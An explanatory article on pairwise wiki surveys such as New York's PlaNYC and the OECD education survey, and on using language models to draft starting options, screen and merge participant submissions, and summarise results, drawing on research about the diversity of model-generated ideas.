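# Language models in wiki surveys: drafting the starting options, sorting submissions and explaining results

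## What a pairwise wiki survey is and where language models are used in it

A pairwise wiki survey has one question and many possible answers. Respondents choose between two answers at a time and may add new ones, which later respondents also vote on. The votes produce a ranked list of answers. City governments and international organisations have used the method to learn a group's top priorities without fixing the list of options in advance.

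The method responds to an old disagreement in survey research about open and closed questions. Answers to a closed question are easy to count, but people tend to stay within the choices on the form. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) cites a test in which researchers asked people what they value in a job. Nearly everyone given the closed version picked one of its five answers, but nearly 60% of those given the open version gave an answer outside those five. Interviews catch such answers but cost more and are harder to analyse. Matthew Salganik, a sociologist at Princeton, and Karen Levy, then at New York University, proposed a survey that respondents partly write themselves, much as contributors write Wikipedia. Votes measure the support for each contribution.

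### One respondent's path

In October 2010 the New York City Mayor's Office opened such a survey to gather ideas for PlaNYC 2030, the city's sustainability plan. The survey had one question, which of two ideas was better for "creating a greener, greater New York City". A resident might see one idea for letting the public play in schoolyards and another for planting more trees where asthma is common. After she clicked on the one she preferred, the site recorded her vote and showed her another pair. The Mayor's Office was the organiser, the body that writes the question, controls the options and reports the result. It supplied 25 starting options (also known as seeds) from its earlier outreach, because the first respondents need something to compare.

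A respondent with no preference could click "I can't decide" and get a new pair. In an earlier survey, Salganik and Levy found that one respondent clicked that button until a favourite option came up, then voted for it. They therefore exclude from their analysis any vote cast right after an "I can't decide", accepting that this also discards some honest votes. Other ways of promoting an option are laborious because the software picks the pairs. In a pool of 269 options, which New York's eventually reached, a given option appears in about one of every 135 pairs if pairs are drawn evenly.

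A respondent could type in her own idea at any time. If the Mayor's Office approved it, the idea joined the option pool, the set of all options open to voting at a given time, and later respondents saw it in pairs like any other option.

Salganik and Levy put the ranked list on a separate screen from the voting so that people would not see other people's opinions while they chose. The list is ordered by score, which is the estimated chance, from 0 to 100, that an option beats another randomly chosen option from the pool for a randomly chosen respondent. An option with a score of 80 should win about 80% of such matchups, but this does not mean that 80% of residents support it. Every vote is a choice between two options, so a pool full of unpopular ideas would still produce a winner, and an option's score depends on what else is in the pool.

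A participant could leave after one vote or stay for hundreds. The site had no login. It counted each browser session as one respondent and closed a session after ten idle minutes, so a person who came back the next day counted twice.

### Greedy, collaborative, adaptive

Salganik and Levy base this design on three principles. One is that a wiki survey should be *greedy*, meaning it takes as much or as little as each person will give. An ordinary questionnaire has a fixed length, so people who want to do less are treated as a problem and nobody can do more. On the web, however, some people contribute far more than others. If the two surveys in the paper had kept only the first ten responses from each person and dropped everyone who gave fewer, they would have lost about three quarters of their responses. The drawback is that a few very active people supply much of the data, and the analysis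 has to correct for this.

A wiki survey should be *collaborative*, in that respondents can add information the organiser did not foresee. Later respondents vote on these additions, whereas anything written in the "other" box on many questionnaires reaches only the analyst.

The third principle, *adaptive*, is that to be efficient, the survey should use the votes it already has to decide what to ask next. An option added in the third month has had less time to collect votes than a starting option, so the website shows pairs with few votes more often, up to a cap that stops the same pair from coming up repeatedly. Salganik and Levy considered more ambitious schemes that would always pick the statistically most informative pair, but they warn that such pairs may be unpleasant to answer, and that a respondent who gives up early contributes less in total.

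### New York and the OECD

The paper tests the method on PlaNYC and on a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Before a meeting of education ministers, the OECD asked people around the world about "the most important action we need to take in education today".

| | PlaNYC | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Voting period | 7 October 2010 to 30 January 2011 | 15 September to 15 October 2010 |
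| Respondents (browser sessions) | 1,436 | 1,668 |
| Responses | 31,893 | 28,852 |
| Valid votes | 26,688 | 25,393 |
| "I can't decide" | 3,178 | 2,128 |
| Invalid votes | 2,027 | 1,331 |
| Starting options | 25 | 60 |
| Submissions | 464 | 534 |
| Submissions approved | 244 | 231 |
| Options in the pool at the end | 269 | 285 |
| Submissions among the ten highest scores | 8 | 7 |

Of the OECD's 60 starting options, 25 came from an internal pilot, and the OECD withdrew 6 of the 60 during the survey. In New York, the Mayor's Office uploaded some submissions in bulk from paper notes taken at community meetings and did not record which ones. Neither survey drew a random sample, so the results describe only the people who took part.

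The last row of the table shows the best-known result. Participants supplied most of the top ten in both surveys, but they had also supplied most of the pool (91% in New York and 81% for the OECD). A larger share of the starting options reached the top ten. In New York, 2 of 25 did, compared with 8 of 244 approved submissions. For the OECD, it was 3 of the 54 that remained, compared with 7 of 231. These counts are too small to prove much, but they fit what Salganik and Levy report about the scores as a whole. Submissions had a lower average score than starting options and a wider spread, and there were many more of them. A large and uneven collection will usually contain some of the best options as well as some of the worst. The reason to open a survey to submissions is to get those few excellent ones, which the organiser cannot identify beforehand.

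Salganik and Levy also interviewed officials at both institutions, and the organisers of six other surveys, about the submissions that had scored well. Some contained ideas the organisers had not thought of. One New Yorker proposed plugging ships into the electricity grid so that they would not idle in port. This combined energy and freight, which the Mayor's Office handled separately. Other submissions put a familiar idea in new words. The highest-scoring option in New York was "Keep NYC's drinking water clean by banning fracking in NYC's watershed" (fracking is a drilling technique for oil and gas). The office already had this aim, but its staff would have written "protect the watershed". OECD staff said much the same of "Teach to think, not to regurgitate". Participants therefore contributed wording as well as ideas, and tidying a submission can destroy that wording.

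### Language models, embeddings and clustering

In 2010 officials wrote the starting options for these surveys, judged nearly a thousand submissions and interpreted the ranking themselves. Software can now do much of that work using language models, embeddings and clustering. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. With further training it follows instructions, so an organiser can give it a survey question and get twenty fluent answers. The answers are plausible given the text the model learned from, but they may not be what the residents of a particular city would say. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that a computer can measure how close two texts are in meaning. "Ban fracking near our reservoirs" and "Keep gas drilling out of the watershed" have no words in common, yet their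 embeddings should be near each other. Clustering sorts texts into groups by similarity of meaning, usually by grouping embeddings that are close together. Nobody has to define the groups beforehand, but a person or a language model has to name them afterwards. Closeness often reflects topic more than opinion, so a demand to permit fracking can be very near a demand to ban it.

### All Our Ideas, from Princeton to Iceland

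Both surveys ran on All Our Ideas, a free website that lets anyone set up a pairwise wiki survey. It grew out of conversations between Salganik and Josh Weinstein, then president of Princeton's undergraduate student government, about how to collect and rank students' ideas. Their first survey opened in November 2008 and the public site opened in February 2010, according to All Our Ideas' *About this project*. The Princeton site eventually hosted 27,620 surveys with 60.8 million votes, according to All Our Ideas' *Bringing survey research into the digital age*.

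Salganik later announced on the All Our Ideas blog that the project would move to the Citizens Foundation, a non-profit in Iceland and the United States that has built software for public participation since 2008. The tool would stay free and open source, and the new version would have "GPT-4 integration". Salganik did not specify what GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, would do in a survey. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a survey on AI risks that the foundation's version hosted for OpenAI in June 2023. Workers in New Jersey later ranked their concerns about generative AI, according to Citizens Foundation's *Blog*.

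The foundation now offers wiki surveys in two forms, as a standalone site and as a type of group inside Your Priorities, its larger platform for public consultation. Citizens Foundation's *All Our Ideas*, as of July 2026, lists AI translation, moderation and analytics for the Your Priorities form. Citizens Foundation's *Your Priorities*, as of June 2026, describes translation covering nearly 200 languages, software that screens every contribution for toxicity and alerts human moderators, and analysis that includes automatic clustering of ideas and a breakdown by topic. The foundation mentions drafting only as one of the jobs for "AI agents", programs that carry out a chain of tasks with a language model, and does not connect these agents with the starting options of a wiki survey. It lists no AI functions for the standalone site.

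In mid-2026 the foundation's own documentation described translation, moderation and analysis, but did not confirm the fourth function an organiser might look for, drafting. Drafting may still exist, because a feature list can leave functions out. The list is also weak evidence of how the listed functions work, because the foundation does not name the models behind them, and some tasks, such as screening for toxicity, do not require a language model. An organiser who needs to know can check the code. Citizens Foundation keeps copies of the original All Our Ideas programs on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, alongside the Your Priorities application, and its *Built in the open* states that everything the foundation runs is open source.

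While the site was still at Princeton, Salganik advised against machine translation of submissions because they were shorter than 140 characters and relied on a lot of implicit knowledge. He recommended either a separate survey in each language or linked surveys in which the organiser translates every new submission and adds it to the other surveys, as Catholic Relief Services had done. Language models translate better than the tools of that time, but submissions are still just as short, and when an option is mistranslated, people vote on something its author did not propose.

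### Where a model can enter

Translation aside, there are four points in a wiki survey where an organiser can hand work to a language model.

Before voting opens, a language model can draft the starting options. An option is AI-drafted if a language model worded it first, even if a person edited it afterwards. In *‘Generative CI’ through Collective Response Systems*, a paper on systems in which a group supplies both the answers and the votes, Ovadya (2023) allows generative models to supply answers too. He writes that the system should treat these answers like participants' answers and may flag where they came from. Even with equal treatment in the vote, AI-drafted starting options are not in an equal position, because they are there first and show newcomers what sort of answer seems to belong. This raises a worry about agenda-setting, which is influence on the result through the choice of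 what people are asked to compare, apart from how they vote.

While voting is under way, a model can screen submissions and merge duplicates, which are options that make the same claim in different words. In 2010 the organisers rejected 220 of 464 submissions in New York and 303 of 534 at the OECD as inappropriate or duplicative. A model in that role would rule on a large share of what participants write. It could also make harmful mistakes that are hard to notice. If "protect the watershed" was already in the pool, a program that compares meanings might have treated the fracking ban as a duplicate, and New York would have lost its highest-scoring option.

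When the pool has grown to several hundred options, a model can group them into themes. Grouping by itself doesn't change votes or scores, but it affects what readers learn from the results, since few people will read 269 lines and most will look at the headings.

Finally, a model can explain the results in prose, for officials or the public. It has limited data for this, because a vote records which of two options a person chose but not why. If an official asks a model why New Yorkers put the fracking ban first, the model will probably give a reason even though the votes don't contain one.

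## Drafting the starting options with a language model

New York's 25 starting options came from outreach the city had already done. An organiser without earlier outreach to draw on can get a hundred options from a language model within minutes, though deciding what to ask for and editing the results take longer.

### From the question to a shortlist

Suppose a town council wants to improve its buses. Its staff first have to decide what to ask and what counts as an answer. "What do you think about the buses?" would bring in forecasts ("Fewer people will take the bus in ten years"), worries ("Older people can't get to the hospital") and proposals ("Run buses on Sundays"). A resident choosing between a forecast and a proposal would have to weigh how likely the forecast is against how good the proposal is, and nobody could interpret her vote. The council wants proposals, so it asks, "Which change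 would do more to improve our buses?"

Having every option complete the same sentence helps to keep the options in one form. In OpenAI's 2023 survey, as Citizens Foundation describes it, the options completed a sentence ending "I want to make sure...", so each one was a wish. New Jersey instead chose worries as its options, which Citizens Foundation's *New Jersey AI Task Force* (2024) calls "potential problems".

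Before anyone prompts a model, the staff list the areas that the options should cover: frequency, hours, routes, fares, stops, access for disabled passengers, information and safety. They do this first because forty fluent drafts look like a complete list, and someone who has just read them may not notice that none mentions wheelchairs. Then they write a prompt, in which the parts in italics change from run to run:

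> Residents of a town of 40,000 people will vote on answers to the question "Which change would do more to improve our buses?" Write 12 answers about *fares and tickets* that *a nurse who works nights and lives outside the town* might give. Each answer must propose one change that the council or the bus company could make. Start each with a verb and use 5 to 12 everyday words. Do not give reasons or mention benefits. Do not repeat a proposal in other words. Include some changes that many residents would oppose.

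The staff run the prompt for each area, with a different person each time, on models from three companies. Citizens Foundation advertises that Policy Synth, its toolkit of AI agents, can run the same analysis through GPT, Claude and Gemini side by side. Eight areas, three models and twelve answers per run make 288 drafts. The staff pool them in one spreadsheet, with a column recording the model and prompt behind each draft. They then hide that column and shuffle the rows so that the editor judges only the text.

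These invented drafts contain the faults an editor should look for:

| Draft | Problem | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Run buses until midnight and make them free for under-18s | Two claims, so a vote could be for either | "Run buses until midnight" and "Make buses free for under-18s" |
| Create a more connected and welcoming network for everyone | A vague benefit with no change attached | Cut |
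| Extend evening service hours | Near-repeat of "Run buses until midnight" | Cut |
| Stop neglecting the eastern estates and give them back their bus | Loaded wording | "Bring back the bus to the eastern estates" |
| Show live arrival times at stops so passengers feel confident and in control | Argues for itself and is too long | "Show live arrival times at every stop" |
| Implement demand-responsive transit in low-density areas | Jargon | "Let people in the villages book a minibus by phone" |
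| Raise parking charges to pay for more buses | None | Unchanged |

The charge in the parking proposal pays for the buses, so residents should judge the two parts together. A rule that splits every compound sentence would turn the proposal into two separate options, an unpopular charge and a bus service that appears to be free.

Editing the options to the same length, tone and reading level keeps voters comparing the proposals rather than the writing. This editing applies only to the organiser's own options. New York's winning submission, which proposed banning fracking, would not have met this standard because it stated the proposal's benefit as well as the proposal.

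Next, the staff compare the edited list with something the models did not write, such as the bus company's complaints log, the minutes of public meetings or fifty answers to an open question. They add any item from this source that has no close match among the drafts. They can keep drafts that have no match in the source, since complaints logs have gaps too. Finally, they cut the list to a length that the expected number of votes can support.

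### How many options the votes can support

Each vote is a choice between two options, so V votes produce 2V appearances. If the software spreads these evenly across K options, each option appears 2V/K times. With 96 options, the number New Jersey used, 20,000 votes would give each option about 417 appearances. New York's respondents cast about 19 valid votes per session, and at that rate 20,000 votes would take roughly 1,080 sessions.

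The number of appearances limits how precisely the organiser can know a score. For an option that wins about half its contests, the 95% margin of error is about 98 ÷ √n points, where n is the number of appearances. With 20,000 votes:

| Options in the pool | Appearances per option | Margin of error | Votes per possible pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,600 | ±2.5 points | 67 |
| 48 | 833 | ±3.4 points | 18 |
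| 96 | 417 | ±4.8 points | 4.4 |
| 192 | 208 | ±6.8 points | 1.1 |
| 384 | 104 | ±9.6 points | 0.3 |

These margins are optimistic because they treat every vote as independent, but a few people usually cast many of the votes. The last column matters less than it seems to because an option's score depends on its contests against all the others. A survey can rank 192 options reasonably well even if most pairs come up only once.

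The pool also has to leave room for submissions. Suppose the council expects 20,000 votes and wants each option to appear at least 200 times. Each vote compares two options, so the pool can grow to 200. If the council starts with 96 options, residents can add 104, and if it starts with 40, they can add 160. New York's valid votes gave its final 269 options an average of about 198 appearances each. Options that joined later had less time to collect appearances, and the site's preference for pairs with few votes makes up only part of the difference.

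Most organisers will have far fewer votes than New York. Citizens Foundation counts 30,957 wiki surveys since 2010, with 1,746,697 answers and 69,165,403 votes, an average of about 56 answers and 2,200 votes per survey. A few very large surveys probably raise both averages. With 2,200 votes, 96 starting options would get about 46 appearances each and a margin of error of ±14 points, even if residents added no ideas. For a survey of that size, 20 to 30 starting options are plenty, so the council would have to cut about 90% of its 288 drafts.

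### How varied model-written lists are

Near-repeats are a problem when so few drafts survive, and models produce a lot of them. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas from students on an American MBA course with 200 from GPT-4. The products had to be for college students and able to sell for $50 or less. The student ideas dated from 2021, before chatbots were in common use. The researchers used embeddings to measure how similar in meaning each pair of ideas within a group was. The average similarity was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 for GPT-4 with a plain prompt. It rose to 0.43 when the prompt included six successful ideas from earlier classes, so an organiser who pastes in a few favourite options as examples may get a slightly narrower list.

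Some of this gap could have come from style, since a model phrases everything in much the same way. To check, the researchers had a model rephrase all 400 ideas, and 80% to 90% of the gap remained. They also reanalysed data from three other research teams. The model-written ideas were more alike in every comparison, though the gap varied a great deal. In one data set, on alternative uses for everyday objects, the similarity score was 0.19 for GPT-3's ideas and 0.17 for those of Dutch students.

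Survey participants said they were more likely to buy GPT-4's products than the students', and 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas came from the model. Because the individual ideas were good, an editor who approves drafts one at a time could approve every item and still end up with a repetitive list.

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) argue that embeddings exaggerate how much more diverse people's ideas are than a model's. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because the wording differed, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71 because both mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. The researchers instead used language models to sort each idea by the area of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which allows 810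 combinations. They asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for ten fitness products each. The people covered 208 combinations and the model 89. The standardised gap was two to three times as large when measured with embeddings. Relying on language models to sort the ideas is a weakness, but the ranking of the groups held when a different model did the sorting.

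The question itself also makes answers look alike. Jiang and colleagues claimed in 2025 that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the results formed just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and 750 responses. They found a river in 80.5% of the responses and many rarer metaphors in the rest, including sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. They also tested the similarity threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence, and found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt passed it despite expressing different ideas. Neither team collected metaphors from people, so their results do not show how models compare with people.

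The source of the long tail is useful to an organiser. Some responses offered several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those. A model that has to give a single answer tends to give the most common one. Terwiesch and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o's product ideas were much more alike when they asked for one idea in each of many fresh sessions than when they asked for long lists. Newer models may vary even less. When Deng and colleagues counted only the first idea from each person or session, groups of ten people covered about 14 of the 28 categories, GPT-4o about 9, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, about 4. Running a prompt several times is therefore worthwhile only if each run produces a list and the prompt changes between runs.

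### Prompting, personas and mixed models

Terwiesch and colleagues tested a range of remedies on the same product task. Their diversity score is one minus the average similarity, so higher is more varied:

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
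| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o told to draft short ideas, make them more varied, then write them out | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o with one idea per session | 0.452 |

Asking for bolder ideas made the list less varied, because the model kept proposing the same supposedly bold features, especially scents. The list pooled from several models was about as varied as the students' ideas, but GPT-4 Turbo alone scored 0.756 for variety, so pooling added little to the best single model. Pooling mainly protects an organiser who does not know which model is best from choosing a poor one. For example, o3-mini scored only 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers.

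Mixing models does not correct for habits they share. *IDEAFix* (2026), which tested ways of prompting for original ideas, reports that prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different companies still converged and strongly favoured digital and technological solutions. In the bus survey, all three models would then suggest apps and display screens, and perhaps none would suggest a bench. The list of areas guards against this better than adding a fourth model would.

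The evidence for personas is stronger. Deng and colleagues suggest that they help because each person knows a small and peculiar set of things, whereas a model draws on the same blend of everyone's writing in every session. A persona gives the session a different starting point. In their experiment, 99 ordinary personas picked at random from a public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised GPT-4o's total to 208 combinations, the same as the people's. Personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs raised it to only 164, although their disadvantage was smaller with GPT-5.6 Sol.

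Within a session, however, a model given an ordinary persona kept returning to that persona's concerns and opened up new categories more slowly than it did without one. To counter this, the researchers had the model write short titles, revise them to be more different from each other and only then write out the ideas. With 83 participants or sessions in each group, personas combined with this procedure produced 240 combinations, compared with 196 for people. The conditions ranked in the same order with two newer models. The extra steps helped less when the model wrote its ideas one at a time.

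A preregistered experiment on metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), came to the opposite conclusion about personas. The researchers built personas from their participants' backgrounds, used models from three families, prompted them in the participants' native languages and raised the randomness setting. Every simulated pool of metaphors was still less varied than every human pool, and raising the randomness further produced only broken text.

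Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A model can recombine a product's use, buyer and form almost indefinitely, and Deng and colleagues' measure gives credit for every new combination, including those that nobody would want. A metaphor depends more on finding an unusual comparison. A survey option such as "Run buses until midnight" is probably more like a product, but none of these experiments tested options for a public consultation. An organiser has good reason to use personas, such as the nurse in the council's prompt, to get different drafts, but those drafts are not evidence of what nurses or anyone else wants.

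Generating more ideas also helps. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased a pool of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student idea to the nearest model idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. These results favour drafting several hundred options and keeping thirty. The outside list is still necessary because even a large pool misses some ideas that people think of.

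### When to draft and when to ask people first

The clearest advantage of a model is speed. Another model draft also costs almost nothing, while Terwiesch and colleagues cite estimates of tens to hundreds of dollars for each idea from a corporate brainstorming session. New Jersey's team used language models to write its list of concerns, according to Citizens Foundation's *From 2,200 Worker Voices to AI Policy* (2025). *Policy Synth*, from the GovLab, a research group that works on public problem-solving, describes a case study in which AI tools turned ideas into workable proposals faster than people could alone. The GovLab develops Policy Synth with Citizens Foundation, and the study concerned policy solutions rather than starting options, so it is only indirect support.

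A model can also draft options on topics the staff know little about, which matters most to a small organisation with no record of earlier meetings. It can put officials' language into plain words. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style, average willingness to buy hardly changed, which suggests that a rewrite need not make an idea more or less attractive. The appeal of individual ideas may still have changed, since the ratings before and after correlated at only 0.53, though using different raters would also lower that figure. A model can also draft in several languages at once, which would suit a survey like New Jersey's that opened in English and Spanish. Someone fluent in both languages still has to check that the two versions of each option make the same claim.

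People know things that a model has no way of knowing, however many options it drafts. A resident may know, for example, that the number 9 bus leaves four minutes before the train arrives. People also bring their own wording, as with New York's fracking ban. Using a model to draft options also raises a question of legitimacy. Citizens Foundation's *People Decide* (2024) holds that "AI should not speak for citizens". Drafting the first options does not break that rule as long as residents can add to them and vote them down.

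The experiments suggest that people should supply the content and a model should help with the wording. GPT-4o produced a much more varied list when students had identified the problems than with a plain prompt. In the metaphor experiment, writers who used AI to refine their own ideas produced work as varied as before, while the work of those who started from AI-generated ideas became more alike. People who wrote in English as a second language had contributed the most variety, but that advantage was no longer detectable once AI supplied the ideas.

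If the council can get even fifty open answers from passengers, those should form the core of its starting options. A model can then shorten them, split any that make two claims, and draft options for any area that nobody mentioned. If there is no time to ask passengers, the council can use model drafts alone, but it should start with a short list and let residents add most of the options.

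## Screening, merging and grouping what participants submit

Once the bus survey opens and residents start adding proposals, the council has to decide on each one quickly, because an idea that waits a week for approval loses a week of votes. New York and the OECD rejected about half of the submissions as inappropriate or duplicative. Staff can spot an inappropriate proposal by reading it on its own, but to find a duplicate they have to compare it with everything already in the pool.

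### From submission to decision

The council first saves the resident's exact words, with the time and the browser session. Every later step works on a copy, so staff can undo a mistake.

The next step is screening, which works best when the model is asked three separate questions: does the text make sense, does it abuse or threaten anyone, and does it answer the survey question? With a single instruction to remove unsuitable entries, staff would see the model's decision but not the reason for it.

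Nonsense is easy to recognise, but abuse is harder because filters often react to the subject of a text. A filter might block a serious proposal such as "Put a guard on the night bus after the stabbing" because it mentions violence. In the working paper *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys*, political scientist Yamil Velez (2024) reports on a 2023 survey about negative political claims. No slurs reached other participants, but the automatic filter wrongly blocked about 12% of submissions for mentioning topics such as abuse or violence. One of these was the internet joke that Senator Ted Cruz is the Zodiac killer.

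Relevance is the hardest of the three to judge, and the organiser often has a stake in the answer. "Sack the head of the bus company" answers the council's question, even if the bus company objects to it. Models can also wrongly treat opinions as irrelevant. *Large Language Models' Accuracy in Emulating Human Experts' Evaluation of Public Sentiments* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on social media messages about heated tobacco products. The model matched the human label for only 57% of short messages, and in most of the mismatches it labelled a message neutral or irrelevant when people had found an opinion in it. Newer models probably do better, but one with the same tendency would reject opinions that the survey is meant to collect. The council should therefore let the model admit submissions on its own but have a person review every proposed rejection.

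Staff can then correct spelling and split submissions that make two proposals, but they should otherwise keep the resident's wording, since New York's best-scoring option owed much to its wording. Software can help with the splitting. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) presents a method for a French citizen consultation that breaks long contributions into self-contained arguments. Small models with extra training on examples matched or beat large ones at reproducing the splits and labels that people had made. A council could run a model of that size on its own computers, without sending residents' words to an outside company.

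To look for duplicates, a program turns the submission into an embedding and lists the five or ten closest options in the pool. If the real match ranks lower, nobody will compare it with the submission. In a small survey, the council's staff can avoid that risk by giving a language model the whole pool. A pool of 269 options at a dozen words each comes to about 3,200 words, which a current model can read in one go.

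Then a model or a person judges whether any option on the list makes the same claim. The prompt could read:

> Residents are answering the question "Which change would do more to improve our buses?" Compare the new answer with each answer on the list. If a reasonable resident could support one and oppose the other, they are different answers. Check who would benefit, where, when and by how much, and whether both changes go in the same direction. For each listed answer, reply *same*, *broader*, *narrower*, *opposite* or *different*, and quote the words you based the reply on. If you are not sure, reply *different*.

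A resident who submits an idea is a better judge of what she meant than the model or the staff. A site without logins can't contact her later, so it has to ask before she leaves: "Someone has already suggested 'Run buses until midnight'. Is that your idea?" Some people will click yes just to get on with voting, so the log should keep her original text as well as record that she agreed to the merge.

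Finally the council admits the submission, merges it with an existing option or rejects it. A merged submission does not appear in the voting. The existing option keeps its wording, because people have already voted on those words. If the newcomer expresses the same idea much better, the staff can admit it as a separate option and accept a duplicate, whose effect on the scores is the subject of the next section. An invented log might look like this:

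| Submission | Closest option in the pool | Similarity | Judgement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last one home is way too early, make it 12 | Run buses until midnight | 0.71 | Same | Merge |
| Never raise parking charges to pay for buses | Raise parking charges to pay for more buses | 0.93 | Opposite | Admit |
| Make buses free for over-65s | Make buses free for under-18s | 0.91 | Different people benefit | Admit |
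| Bring back the 14 | Bring back the bus to the eastern estates | 0.68 | Same, if the 14 served the estates | Staff check the old route, then merge |
| Sack the head of the bus company | Show live arrival times at every stop | 0.35 | Different | Admit |
| asdfgh | None | – | Nonsense | Reject |

The full log also needs to include the model's name and version, the prompt, and who confirmed each rejection. If the council publishes the log with abusive texts removed, residents can find out what happened to their ideas and raise objections.

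### Why a similarity threshold is not enough

Merging everything above a fixed similarity score would be simpler than judging, but no cut-off works for the log above. The usual score, cosine similarity, is 1 for identical texts and falls as their embeddings diverge. Any cut-off low enough to merge the first submission also merges the second and third, because embeddings mostly reflect the topic, which the opposed proposals share.

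Velez (2025) reports in the published version of *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* that a similarity cut-off of 0.80 treated "Biden is a tax cheat" and "Trump is a tax cheat" as the same claim, while 0.95 missed real duplicates. He settled on 0.90. When he reran the submissions at different cut-offs, 0.99 left four versions of the claim that Joe Biden had dementia, and 0.90 still left two. Embedding models also differ in the scores they give, so an organiser can't simply copy his cut-off.

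Another pair of claims from his survey illustrates how a wrong merge can hide a difference in ratings. Participants rated the accuracy of each claim on a scale from 1 to 4. The claim that Trump planned to deport all undocumented people averaged 3.32, while the claim that he would deport all immigrants if he won in 2024 averaged 1.91. The wording is similar, and an organiser in a hurry might have combined them. Few people rated either claim (the standard errors are 0.31 and 0.19), but the gap is too wide to be due to chance alone.

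A threshold can also join unlike claims through a chain of near-matches. Suppose the software adds a text to a group whenever it is close to anything already in the group:

1. Run the last bus at midnight
2. Run buses later on Saturdays
3. Run more buses on Saturdays
4. Run more buses to the hospital

Each proposal resembles the one before it, but the first and last have only buses in common. If the group appears in the voting as "Run the last bus at midnight", participants can no longer vote on the hospital proposal. The council can prevent this by comparing each new submission only with the option that voters see, not with the submissions already merged into it. A program that sorts a whole batch at once can do the same by requiring every submission in a group to match every other.

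Mistakes in grouping options under headings matter less than mistakes in merging them, because every option stays in the voting. The proposals to raise parking charges and never to raise them both belong under "Parking". The same clustering software can produce both headings and merges, so staff need to specify which they want.

### Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys

Velez's system lets respondents write questions for an ordinary opinion survey. A participant answers an open question, and a language model turns the answer into a short item that other people can rate. Filters check the item for redundancy, toxicity and relevance. If it passes, it joins a bank of items. The participant rates her own item and several from the bank, and a multi-armed bandit algorithm uses those ratings to select which items the next participant sees.

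The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, with different, unknown payout rates. He has to spend coins to find the best machine, but every coin he puts in a poor one is a loss. In the survey, each item is a machine and a high rating is a payout. Velez used a version called Gaussian Thompson sampling. For each item, the computer draws a random number from a bell curve centred on the item's average rating, with a variance of 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of ratings so far. It repeats the draws many times, and an item's chance of being shown is the share of rounds in which it has the highest number.

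Suppose item A averages 4.2 from 40 ratings, item B 4.0 from 5 ratings, and item C 3.0 from 40. A comes out on top in about 68% of rounds and B in about 32%. B's share is so high because five ratings leave a lot of doubt about it. If it still averaged 4.0 after 40 ratings, its share would fall to about 18%. C would almost never win, so Velez set a minimum chance of 1% to ensure that items like it still appear sometimes. He also weights the ratings in the analysis to correct for the items' unequal chances of appearing.

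He ran two main studies through an online panel:

| | Negative political claims | Important issues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 6–7 July 2023 | 11–13 September 2023 |
| Participants | 319 Latinos in the United States | 820 Americans, with quotas for age, race and gender |
| Starting items | 4 claims from Latino-oriented fact-checking sites | 8 issues from Gallup polls |
| Items from the bank per person | 4 | 8 |
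| Rating | Accuracy, 1 to 4 | Personal importance, 1 to 5 |
| Check for duplicates | Reject above 0.90 similarity | GPT-4 sees the five closest items and decides |

In the study of claims, participants submitted the most widely believed items, which the fact-checkers had not listed. The top two, both at 3.54, were that the Republican Party opposes abortion and same-sex marriage, and that Trump used the presidency to enrich himself, his family and his friends. The lowest, at 1.50, was that there had been a major explosion near the White House that year. Velez had trained a small model on 87 hand-labelled examples to keep out value judgements such as "Democrats lie". It still let through "It was passed by a Republican governor", which is meaningless unless the reader knows what "it" was. Participants rated that item low, so the bandit soon showed it to few people.

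In the study of issues, cost of living and several healthcare items received the highest ratings, while Gallup's "Race Relations" and "Ethics, Moral, and Family Decline" were among the lower-rated. Participants also added issues that a standard list would probably omit, such as privacy protections and candidate transparency. But the comparison with Gallup's items is not quite even, because participants also rated their own issues, and Velez reports that they gave these an average of 4.7, compared with 3.43 for the others. One rating from the person who raised an issue has little effect among fifty, but an issue that many people raised may have received many such ratings.

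A smaller study asked 100 people what their city or town officials should deal with. Housing affordability, one of five starting items, had the highest rating. Participants also submitted national and foreign issues, including the war in Gaza, and other people rated some of these as important. A strict screen for relevance to local government would have hidden their interest in these issues.

GPT-4 did not catch every duplicate. It kept both "Healthcare Affordability" and "Healthcare Costs", and both scored near the top. Velez defends such fine distinctions, since a researcher may want to see different sides of one issue, and two similar items do little harm when people rate items one at a time. In a pairwise survey, though, a resident would sometimes have to choose between them. His prompt also shortened each answer to one to three words, so "Close the borders" became "Immigration". That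 suits a question about importance, because people who want opposite policies can agree that immigration matters. It would not work in a wiki survey, where each option has to specify what should happen.

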